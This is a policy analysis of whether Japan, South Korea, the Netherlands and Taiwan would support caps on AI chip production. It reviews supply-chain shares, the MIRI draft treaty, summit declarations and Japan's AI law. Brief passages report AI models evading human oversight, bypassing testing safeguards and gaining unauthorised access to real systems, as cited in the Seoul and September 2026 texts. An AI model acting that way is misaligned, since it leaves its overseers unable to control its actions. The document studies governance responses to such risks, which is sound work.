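# AI risk positions of Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan, and what they signal about limits on AI chips

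## What a cap on AI chip output would ask of the four governments

AI accelerators are chips built for the calculations that artificial intelligence models need, and companies train and run the most capable models on many thousands of them at once. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of these chips but relies on factories, machines and materials from Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan to make them. Since 2023, researchers who fear that advanced AI could escape human control have proposed slowing its development by restricting computing power, and some would restrict the manufacture of the chips. Limits on manufacturing would mainly affect firms in these four places. Their governments have all spoken about the risks of AI, but that does not mean they are ready to shrink one of their largest industries because of those risks.

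### How an AI accelerator is made

An accelerator is several components in one package, built around a logic chip, the processor that does the arithmetic. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, builds up the logic chip's circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does this for almost all leading accelerators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 percent. It also reported that most AI chips came from a single family of TSMC processes, which probably only two or three plants could run.

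The market shares published in 2026 cover more than AI accelerators, for which the older figure of 90 percent is the closer guide. Focus Taiwan, citing the research firm TrendForce, reported in *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) that TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of the world's contract chipmaking in the second quarter. Focus Taiwan also reported that TSMC's share was 69.9 percent over the whole of 2025, with Samsung second at 7.2 percent. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, a market note from the research firm IDC, expected only 44 percent for TSMC in 2026, because IDC's definition also includes packaging firms and companies that manufacture their own designs.

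Foundries print the finest layers of logic chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. Makers of advanced memory also buy them. S&P Global (2026) linked SK Hynix's spending on EUV to competition over high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

South Korea's role in a cap would come through HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix held 50 percent of the HBM market, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent (the rounded shares sum to 101), according to a market report relayed by SamMobile (2026). The two Korean firms together supply about five-sixths of HBM. Samsung's share was only 15 percent a year earlier, so the split between them can change quickly. The two firms have a smaller share of DRAM as a whole, the general type of memory from which HBM is built.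 Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts it at 63 percent in the same quarter, and shows the Chinese maker CXMT rising from 4 to 10 percent within a year.

TSMC then joins the logic chip and the memory stacks in a step called advanced packaging. Zeng reported a capacity target of 125,000 wafers a month for this step. Other firms, many of them also Taiwanese, build the finished accelerators into servers. Tom's Hardware put Foxconn's share of the AI server market at about 40 percent.

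Japanese firms work further upstream. Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO make silicon wafers, JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo make the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography, and Tokyo Electron builds machines that apply those coatings and etch the patterns. These suppliers are less well known than TSMC or ASML, but a modern foundry would struggle to run without them.

The four governments could therefore limit AI chip output in different ways. A limit on TSMC's production or on Korean HBM would reduce the supply of accelerators within months. A Dutch limit on new EUV machines would take years to have that effect, because the machines already installed would keep printing chips unless ASML also stopped servicing them. A cap could start without the consent of all four governments, but it could hardly last if Taiwan refused. It would also need some cooperation from China, which has a smaller chip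 supply chain of its own, and from the United States, where Nvidia and Micron are based.

### Who has proposed limits on hardware

A chip output cap is an agreed limit on how many AI accelerators, or how much total AI computing capacity, manufacturers may produce in a given period. If governments limited only the number of chips, a new generation twice as fast as the last would double the capacity produced each year without breaching the cap.

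The most detailed text is a November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American non-profit that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. The agreement primarily limits training, which it measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a chip performs. It would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is less than it took to train several models already in use by 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would require approval and monitoring.

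To enforce the ban, states would move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators into monitored facilities. The drafters chose that number partly because 16 H100s would have to run continuously for about two years to reach the banned level. Inspectors would then track each new accelerator from the factory to a monitored data centre.

Article VI of the draft, which covers manufacturing, would halt production of AI chips at any plant that inspectors cannot track. It also allows for an optional cap on output, since an Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The cap is meant to prevent what arms-control specialists call breakout, in which a country stockpiles hardware, leaves the agreement and finishes a dangerous system before anyone can stop it. The limits would leave room to replace ageing chips and for "modest expansion".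 Scher and colleagues considered banning new AI chips outright but preferred monitoring, on the grounds that the chips have large benefits in permitted uses.

The question of who would set the ceiling is delicate for all four governments. The Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. The drafters expect that it might later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", which describes Taiwan and the Netherlands fairly well, but the text does not guarantee either a seat. Until then, the United States and China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would jointly decide how much TSMC could make. Both would also have to approve each transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even between members, so ASML could not ship such a machine to Taiwan without Chinese consent.

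Scher and colleagues assume that a coalition led by the two powers could attract nearly all other states and sanction those that were reluctant. MIRI's team has also argued that the coalition need not include every state, provided it controls advanced chips, fabrication plants and cloud access. Both arguments require the cooperation of the four supplier governments but include little explanation of why they would agree. Scher and colleagues concede in their draft that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

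An earlier proposal would give the supplier states a larger role. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for production quotas on high-performance chips, which countries or blocs such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would divide among their own manufacturers. It models these on the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances and on the output agreements of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would administer the cap themselves, and the Netherlands would presumably act through the EU.

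Most other plans of this kind do not cap chip output. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would limit the computation used to train a model. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI draft, would track chip production closely but does not list a production limit among its key elements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) keeps a general halt in reserve for the worst case. It argues that a halt is feasible because there are so few foundries, packaging plants, HBM makers and EUV suppliers, and that a halt is unlikely because the same concentration makes monitoring good enough. This argument is about what is feasible for inspectors and leaves open whether a government would order its largest company to stop.

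### What a cap would cost

The sums at stake are very large. TSMC earned NT$707 billion in net income on revenue of NT$1,270 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 2Q26 Net Income Soars 77% YoY to NT$706.6B Record* (2026). TSMC (2026) attributed 77 percent of its wafer revenue in that quarter to 7-nanometre and more advanced processes. These processes produce AI accelerators but also smartphone processors, which a cap on accelerators would not cover, so 77 percent is an upper bound on the exposed share. For memory, TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecast that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would together earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. Only part of that income depends on AI accelerators.

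How much of this a cap would remove depends on its level. Accelerators typically last only a few years, so a cap near the replacement rate would preserve a substantial business but remove the growth that investors are now paying for. Scarcity could also raise prices, in which case TSMC's profit might fall by less than its volume. OPEC restricts output partly to support prices, and advanced chips are already in short supply. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) tied record foundry revenue to constrained supply of advanced processes, and Zeng reported that TSMC had raised wafer prices by more than 5 percent.

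The Korean firms could also offset part of the loss from a cap by switching HBM capacity back to ordinary memory, which TechInsights says sells at nearly the same price. But ordinary memory is expensive now largely because AI demand drew capacity away from it, so its price would probably fall as that capacity returned.

Equipment makers look worse placed, because much of what ASML and Tokyo Electron sell goes into new production lines, and a lasting ceiling on output would remove much of the reason to build lines for AI chips. Article VIII of the MIRI draft also restricts research into better ways to fabricate AI-relevant chips, which is close to what ASML does. For the Netherlands and Japan, that clause could matter more than the annual ceiling.

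### Five kinds of commitment

Government responses to AI risk can cost a country's chip industry anything from nothing to a great deal. The table orders five kinds of commitment from least to most demanding.

| Commitment | Who has to change behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a risk | Nobody | The declarations of the international AI summits |
| Voluntary testing and reporting | AI developers that choose to take part | The code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process |
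| Legal duties triggered by a compute threshold | Developers that train a model with more than a set amount of computation | South Korea's AI law; the EU's AI Act |
| Limits on who may buy hardware | Sellers, towards particular buyers or countries | Export controls on AI chips |
| Limits on how much hardware is made | Chipmakers and their suppliers, towards every buyer | The annual production limit in the MIRI draft |

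This section judges policies by what a government asks of its own hardware firms. A compute threshold may burden an AI developer, but it does not stop TSMC from selling another chip. Hardware firms do lose sales when governments limit what buyers can purchase. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) describes one such limit, which resembles a cap on output but only restricts the number of accelerators each Chinese customer can buy. When chips are scarce, a foundry can use the same capacity for other customers, so total output need not fall.

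Not every government takes these steps in order. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan has weighed a criminal ban on AI chip exports to China. Taiwan's reasons have much to do with its security and perhaps little to do with runaway AI, so a government's support for export controls doesn't necessarily mean it would limit production.

### The calls to slow down in 2026, and the question they leave

Two appeals from inside the AI industry made the question of a cap more urgent in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, as quoted by Fortune (2026), asks the US government to back an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier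 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among firms in democracies, and attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In a sequel dated November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Neither the letter's request nor Amodei's three steps include a ceiling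 on chip manufacture. Both are milder than an output cap, so a minister or chip executive can welcome them without accepting a cap.

The question is therefore whether the government of Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands or Taiwan has endorsed a limit on how much AI hardware its own industry may make. A minister's statement on the government's behalf, a signed international text, a law or a motion adopted by parliament would count as an endorsement. A warning that AI is moving too fast or a licence requirement for exports would not.

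None of the four governments is known to have endorsed a cap on AI chip output, but the search for an endorsement has been shallow. A general web search found researchers' proposals and American plans to limit buyers, but no government in favour of a cap. The search did not systematically cover ministry archives or the records of the Japanese Diet, the South Korean National Assembly, the Dutch parliament and Taiwan's Legislative Yuan. Those sources could easily contain a minister's written answer or a failed motion that the English-language press missed. The finding is therefore provisional, and it is weaker evidence than a recorded refusal would be.

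## What the AI summit declarations commit their signatories to

Groups of governments have issued seven joint texts about advanced AI since November 2023. Five came out of a series of international AI summits, and a few leaders organised the other two in the autumn of 2026. None limits how much computing power anyone may build or use. Two mention chips, hardware or computing power, in passages about energy efficiency, investment and wider access. All seven are political declarations. Their drafters avoided "shall", the verb that usually creates a treaty obligation, and set no penalty for governments that sign and then do nothing.

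Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands signed mostly the same summit texts, but only the Netherlands signed the two from autumn 2026. Taiwan, which few governments recognise as a state, has signed none. The table also includes the United States and China because a cap on chip output would need some cooperation from both.

| Text | Japan | South Korea | Netherlands | Taiwan | United States | China |
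|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Only through the EU | No | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Paris AI Action Summit statement, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
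| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paris Call for AI safety and security, November 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

### Bletchley: agreement on the danger

The United Kingdom held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because someone misuses them or because they do not do what people intend. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier AI could amplify disinformation.

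The signatories "resolved" to work together on building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and on developing their own policies in response, such as safety testing and more transparency from developers. They accepted that national approaches might differ according to circumstances and law, so almost any policy would satisfy the commitment to develop one. The only date they set was for another summit. The declaration does not mention chips or computing power, and it belongs on the first of the five steps, acknowledging a risk.

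### Seoul: more detail from ministers than from leaders

The second summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted together in May 2024, produced one text from heads of government and another from ministers. On 21 May, the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU agreed to the leaders' text, the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). The Netherlands was not a separate signatory, probably because it was not at the leaders' session rather than because it objected, but it was represented indirectly through the EU.

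The leaders' declaration is less specific about danger than the Bletchley text, referring to a "broad range of risks" without describing any. The leaders "support" the creation of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. They also "continue to focus on" putting the Hiroshima Process code of conduct into practice. They only "note" the safety commitments that companies made at the same summit. In diplomatic drafting, to "note" a document is to acknowledge it without endorsing it.

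Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further the next day, and this time Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all signed. Their statement, reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024), describes two severe risks. The first is that a model might help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The second is that a model might evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The passage on this second risk is the most detailed description of loss of control in the seven texts that all three governments signed.

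The ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks for managing these risks, and their increasing role in promoting outside evaluation of models developed on their territory. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without countermeasures. These thresholds depend on what a model can do and how people use it, not on compute.

The ministers came close to setting a deadline by saying they hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready before the next summit in France. But they worded this as a plan, with an "ambition" of developing "proposals for consideration". The French summit's statement, issued nine months later, contained no thresholds.

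The Seoul Ministerial Statement is also the only one of the seven texts to use the word "chips". Ministers encouraged companies to use resource-efficient models and inputs, such as low-power AI chips. South Korea had both a commercial and an environmental interest in such chips. At the Paris summit the following February, its science ministry presented its work on low-power, high-performance AI chips to other governments, according to OhmyNews' *60개국 '인류·지구 위한 포용적·지속가능한 인공지능(AI) 선언문' 발표*. More efficient chips do not necessarily mean less computing, because a data centre with a fixed electricity supply can run more of them. In the same part of the Seoul statement, ministers promised to make "AI-related resources" easier for small firms and universities to obtain.

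Both Seoul texts are at the first step of the scale. The ministers discussed testing and thresholds, which belong to later steps, but they only described what they might do about them in the future.

### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI. Two South Korean firms also signed, Samsung Electronics and the internet company Naver. No Japanese, Dutch or Taiwanese company did.

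Under the commitments, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It defines thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It then explains how it will keep each model below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If it cannot reduce the risk enough, it promises not to develop or deploy the model.

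This last promise is closer to a limit on AI development than anything in the governments' summit declarations, but each company controls almost every part of it. The company chooses its own thresholds, although it should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. It then judges for itself whether a model has crossed one, and no outside body can overrule its decisions. A company could technically keep the promise by setting high thresholds or by making a generous estimate of how well its safeguards work.

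The companies also promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit. Unlike the ministers' hopes for thresholds, this was a real deadline, and outsiders could easily check whether companies met it. Not all sixteen did, and the commitments set no penalty for missing it.

Samsung is a major chipmaker, but it signed as a developer of AI models, and the commitments concern the risks of the models it builds. They do not require Samsung to ask what customers will do with its high-bandwidth memory, and it could sell memory for a competitor's dangerous model without breaking its commitments. The commitments therefore belong on the second step, voluntary testing and reporting.

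Under one clause, the companies' thresholds should be consistent with international agreements that their home governments have joined. If South Korea signed a stricter agreement, such as a treaty on training limits, Samsung and Naver would have a reason to revise their thresholds.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The leaders at Seoul attached an annex on scientific cooperation, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). It expresses a "shared ambition" to develop an international network and lists steps that the partners "may" take, such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and designing evaluations together. Most of these steps have a practical purpose, because two laboratories can test the same model and reach different results when they phrase the questions or score the answers differently.

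The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as members. Japan and South Korea take part through their own institutes, and the Netherlands through the EU. Members have since tested models jointly, starting with a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1. They have also renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

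The institutes' job is to find out what models can do, not to count chips, and the Statement of Intent gives nobody the right to enter a factory or a data centre. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need inspectors with that right. The network could still contribute to stricter rules, because governments that want to regulate dangerous models need a common way to recognise them. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using the network to develop international technical standards. Segye Ilbo (2026), a South Korean newspaper, reported that OpenAI named South Korea as one of ten countries with a suitable institute.

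### Paris and New Delhi: from danger to access

France and India co-chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in February 2025. Its closing text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, deals mostly with economic and social questions (Canada's Prime Minister's Office, 2025). The signatories wanted to reduce digital divides, avoid concentrated markets and study the effects of AI on jobs. Safety appears mainly in a list of desirable qualities, next to openness and transparency. The statement does not mention biological weapons or systems that evade human control.

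Participants said they had "launched concrete actions", which was partly true. Founding members started a platform for AI in the public interest, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. These projects would tend to increase the supply of computing. The platform would support "compute", data and training so that more people could build AI systems. The only reference to hardware is in a sentence about encouraging investment in sustainable AI systems.

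Sixty countries joined the statement, according to a South Korean science ministry count reported by OhmyNews, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, according to AFP's *AIサミット声明、「国家安全保障」に非対応として英は署名せず*. The United Kingdom had started the summits because it was concerned about dangerous AI, so refusing to sign one of these texts does not by itself show that a government takes the risks lightly.

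The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 has the most signatories and requires the least of them. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers. The countries include the United States, China, Russia and Iran, along with Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The endorsers "take note of" a charter, several sets of principles and various platforms, and the text uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

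On risk, the signatories noted that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects" better, but they named no specific danger and set no deadline. The declaration does not mention chips. In a section on "democratizing AI resources", the signatories recognised the importance of making such resources cheaper and easier to obtain, and a cap on chip output would probably work against that aim.

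The Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration barely reach the first step. Their signatories acknowledged that AI needs to be safe or secure, but in much vaguer terms than the same three governments accepted at Seoul.

### The September 2026 call for control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the next text outside the summit series, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is about a page long and returns to the dangers that the New Delhi Declaration left out. The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They also cited warnings from scientists and executives that development might outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

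Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, signed at the launch on 21 September. Nobody signed for Japan or South Korea, or for the United States, China, Britain, France or India. The list has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because two of the signatories are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. Some newspapers mistakenly reported 22 countries. The call remained open to other leaders, but neither Japan nor South Korea is known to have joined since.

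The signatories addressed three sets of demands to different audiences:

- They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- They asked UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

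The demand for mandatory testing is the strongest of these. If governments wrote it into law, it would create a legal duty like those on the third step of the scale, although the September signatories did not propose to trigger it by the amount of training compute. But they did not promise to pass such a law. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding, does not specify the capability thresholds and does not set up the institution. A government that signs it acknowledges a risk and asks others to act, so signing is still on the first step of the scale.

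The proposed institution is more relevant to a chip cap than anything in the earlier texts, because a cap would need an international body to verify it. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), Stubb personally favours one like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The call itself doesn't specify the institution's form, partly to avoid putting off governments wary of the UN.

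The institution the signatories propose would bring states together once a model had become dangerously capable, whereas a cap on chips is meant to slow development well before that point. InfoCom and Segye Ilbo both reported that the call does not ask anyone to slow or pause AI development, and InfoCom described this as a deliberate choice by the organisers. Jetten's signature therefore cannot count as support for a slowdown, let alone for limits on ASML's customers.

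### The Paris Call: more duties, mostly for developers

France held an online and in-person meeting on AI security on 9 November 2026 and published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) that evening. Unlike the summit declarations, it had governments and companies sign the same text. It also has the longest list of duties in the series, and its main verb is "commit".

The signatories refer to specific risks, namely misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and growing autonomy and misalignment, "including loss of control". They commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare models from different companies.

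The developers also commit to disclosing what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate". They will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training or internal use. They acknowledge that people can remove the safeguards from models whose weights (the numerical values needed to run them) are public, but they promise no particular remedy.

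Governments commit to less. They commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers, and they recognise that the law should determine who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. All the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. The effect of that commitment depends on what standards a country already has, so a government with few rules would have little to enforce.

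The Paris Call is on the second step, like the Seoul company commitments, but is somewhat stronger because governments have also promised to take part in evaluation and incident reporting. It sets no dates or penalties. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* quoted Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, who agreed with the content but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments and noted that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed.

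The duty to be able to shut down a model comes closest to limiting development. It applies to a particular company's model, and shutting that model down would leave the chips available for other work. The Paris Call does not mention chips, computing power or hardware, and none of the companies that signed it makes chips.

### Which governments signed the Paris Call

Official accounts differ on whether Japan is a signatory. The Dutch government posted the text on 10 November under the title *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), listing nine signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian prime minister's office named only six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini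 birleştirdi* (2026). BetaKit gave the same six, also from the Canadian announcement, so the two reports count as one source. Global News included Japan.

Japan did not sign the document. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said that Japan had decided not to, as Sada El-Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* reported. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) also reported that Japan had stayed out, and that Kihara did not want to prejudge any particular approach at this stage. Because Kihara speaks for the Japanese government, his statement is a better authority on what Japan signed than another country's website.

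The Dutch page may reproduce a list of those who attended or whom France expected to sign. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, joined the meeting by video link, which would explain why Japan was on such a list. The Dutch list also omits Sakana AI, a company on the Canadian list, which suggests that the Dutch list was not final. Sakana AI is based in Tokyo, so a Japanese developer appears to have accepted duties in a text that its government declined to sign.

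Japan had little time to consider the document. Kihara said the French government had sent notice of the meeting only late in the previous week, Jiji Press (2026) reported in *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け*. He did not give this as the reason for not signing, and ASCII.jp reported that Tokyo was still considering its response in light of international discussions. Japan could therefore still sign, and A Haber reported that the Paris Call remains open to new signatories, but Japan is not known to have done so.

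The United Kingdom and Sierra Leone probably did not sign either, though the evidence is thinner. Both are missing from the Canadian list, and the case of Japan shows that the Dutch list is unreliable. The Netherlands appears on both lists, so its signature is not in dispute.

South Korea appears on neither. It is not known to have taken part in the meeting, and it is unclear whether France invited it.

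## Japan: voluntary rules and the Hiroshima Process

Japan's government wants countries to manage the risks of advanced AI together, mostly through voluntary rules, while still promoting innovation. In December 2024, an expert panel advised the government to legislate at home only where it could not expect companies to act voluntarily, because heavy regulation might hold back innovation, Jiji Press reported. In its summary of the law that followed, Japan's Cabinet Office (2025) said that the country was slow to develop and use AI and that many citizens felt uneasy about it.

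### How the Hiroshima Process works

Internationally, Japan started the Hiroshima Process during its G7 presidency in 2023. On 30 October that year, the G7 leaders published eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI and a code of conduct that turns them into more detailed actions. A developer that follows the code tests its models for risks before and after release, publishes what they can and cannot do, shares information about incidents and protects the models from theft. It also works on watermarks or similar methods that help people recognise AI-generated content.

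The code lists dangers that developers should look for, including help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. That last item is close to what officials now call loss of control. But the G7 leaders let each company decide whether to follow the code and each government decide how to apply it. The code does not limit how much computing power a developer may use.

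Japan has since tried to extend the process beyond the G7. In May 2024, Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, launched a Friends Group for supporters of the process's aims. It began with 49 countries and regions, including South Korea and the Netherlands but not Taiwan. Members don't have to pass any law, so joining requires very little of a government.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, runs the part of the process that asks most of companies. Since February 2025, developers have been able to fill in a long questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. The questions cover how a company:

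- identifies and evaluates risks
- manages those risks and secures its systems
- informs the public about its models
- governs itself and handles incidents
- marks AI-generated content
- invests in safety research
- directs its work towards wider human interests

Twenty organisations took part in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and large Japanese firms such as NTT, NEC and SoftBank. Outsiders can compare the answers, but the OECD does not audit them, and a company with something to hide can choose not to report.

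The process could still become a basis for binding rules. In November 2026, Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary asked the government to let companies count their Hiroshima reports towards any legal reporting duty, according to 日本時事新聞, a little-known Japanese news site that bases its reporting on Cabinet Office papers.

### A law without penalties

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. Most of the law is about what the government should do. It creates a headquarters in which the prime minister and every other minister set AI policy, and requires them to adopt a basic plan. It also commits the state to supporting research, shared facilities and training.

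According to *日本のAI法制* (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026), only one of the law's 28 articles is in substance addressed to companies. That article, Article 7, requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with national and local policy, but sets no penalty if they do not. Article 16 allows the government to gather information about AI, analyse cases in which improper development or use has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice, but not to issue orders. The government must also review the law as technology and international conditions change.

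Most of the practical detail is in guidelines, and a government summary of the panel's interim report shows that ministers intended them to follow the Hiroshima Process. In February 2026, two ministries proposed guidelines under which companies should build human decisions into AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. These guidelines are not binding either (The Japan News, *AI Agents Should Consult Humans, Say New Rules from Japanese Govt*, 2026). The government was also loosening some binding rules. It planned to let companies collect sensitive personal data without consent for statistical and other limited purposes, partly because businesses wanted more data for training AI (The Japan News, *Japan Govt Seeks to Boost AI Development With Looser Data Protection Regulations*, 2026).

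### Claude Mythos and the revised plan

The cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025, when its main worry was falling behind other countries. The gap was "becoming more conspicuous year by year", according to the draft quoted in The Japan News' *Japanese Govt Plans to Double Staff Tasked with Checking AI Safety* (2025). The drafters wanted to make Japan the best country in the world for developing and using AI. They also planned to double the staff of its AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, from about 30. The institute can test models and advise ministers, but it cannot block a release.

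Four months later, the government faced a more specific danger from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them. Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to it on 7 April 2026. On 14 May, Prime Minister Takaichi called finding vulnerabilities a "race against time" (Jiji Press, *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*). Japan's three largest banks were still trying to get access to the model, so Japan depended on a foreign company to learn how exposed it was.

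The government published a revised plan on 19 June, and the cabinet approved it on 14 July, fourteen weeks after the release of Mythos. This speed annoyed some of the government's business allies. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business federation, complained that companies had less than a week to comment on the draft.

In the revised plan, the government promises to keep strengthening the country's cyber defences and to expand the AI Safety Institute. Asia Today (2026), a South Korean newspaper, reported that the institute would evaluate what models can do in cybersecurity and work with developers and foreign governments to get access to the newest ones. The government would use the results to press makers of IT products to fix flaws sooner. Ministers also committed to a "proactive and constant review" of AI rules, including the AI Promotion Act.

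The same plan calls for faster progress, including putting autonomous AI into practical use early, because its drafters thought national strength depended on it. The plan also adopts the goal of "AI sovereignty", which Jiji Press explained as avoiding too much dependence on particular countries or companies and developing AI in Japan for Japan's own problems.

### Takaichi's statement and the Paris Call

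At the French government's meeting on 9 November 2026, Takaichi went beyond cyberattacks and named two new security challenges from frontier AI, its misuse in attacks and the "loss of control" (ASCII, 2026). Japan had already acknowledged the second danger, of AI that evades human oversight, in the 2024 ministers' statement at Seoul, but now the prime minister herself presented it as a matter of national security and said its effects would cross borders.

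She told the meeting that Japan shared the goal of making frontier AI safe, but that there were various approaches, including different forms of oversight. She said countries should discuss these further with both innovation and risk in mind, and did not conclude that governments should slow AI development. She offered the Hiroshima Process as a common basis and promised to encourage other countries to use it effectively. She also said Japan was reviewing its AI law and wanted to host an AI summit soon.

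Kihara said Japan did not sign the Paris Call because it should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage, which matches what Takaichi had told the meeting. Neither is known to have objected to a specific clause. A plausible reason for their caution is that the government's working group on the AI law had met only once by then. Signing would have committed Japan on evaluation and reporting before it had decided what its own law should require. Deference to Washington is a weaker explanation, because Japan signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025 when the United States refused.

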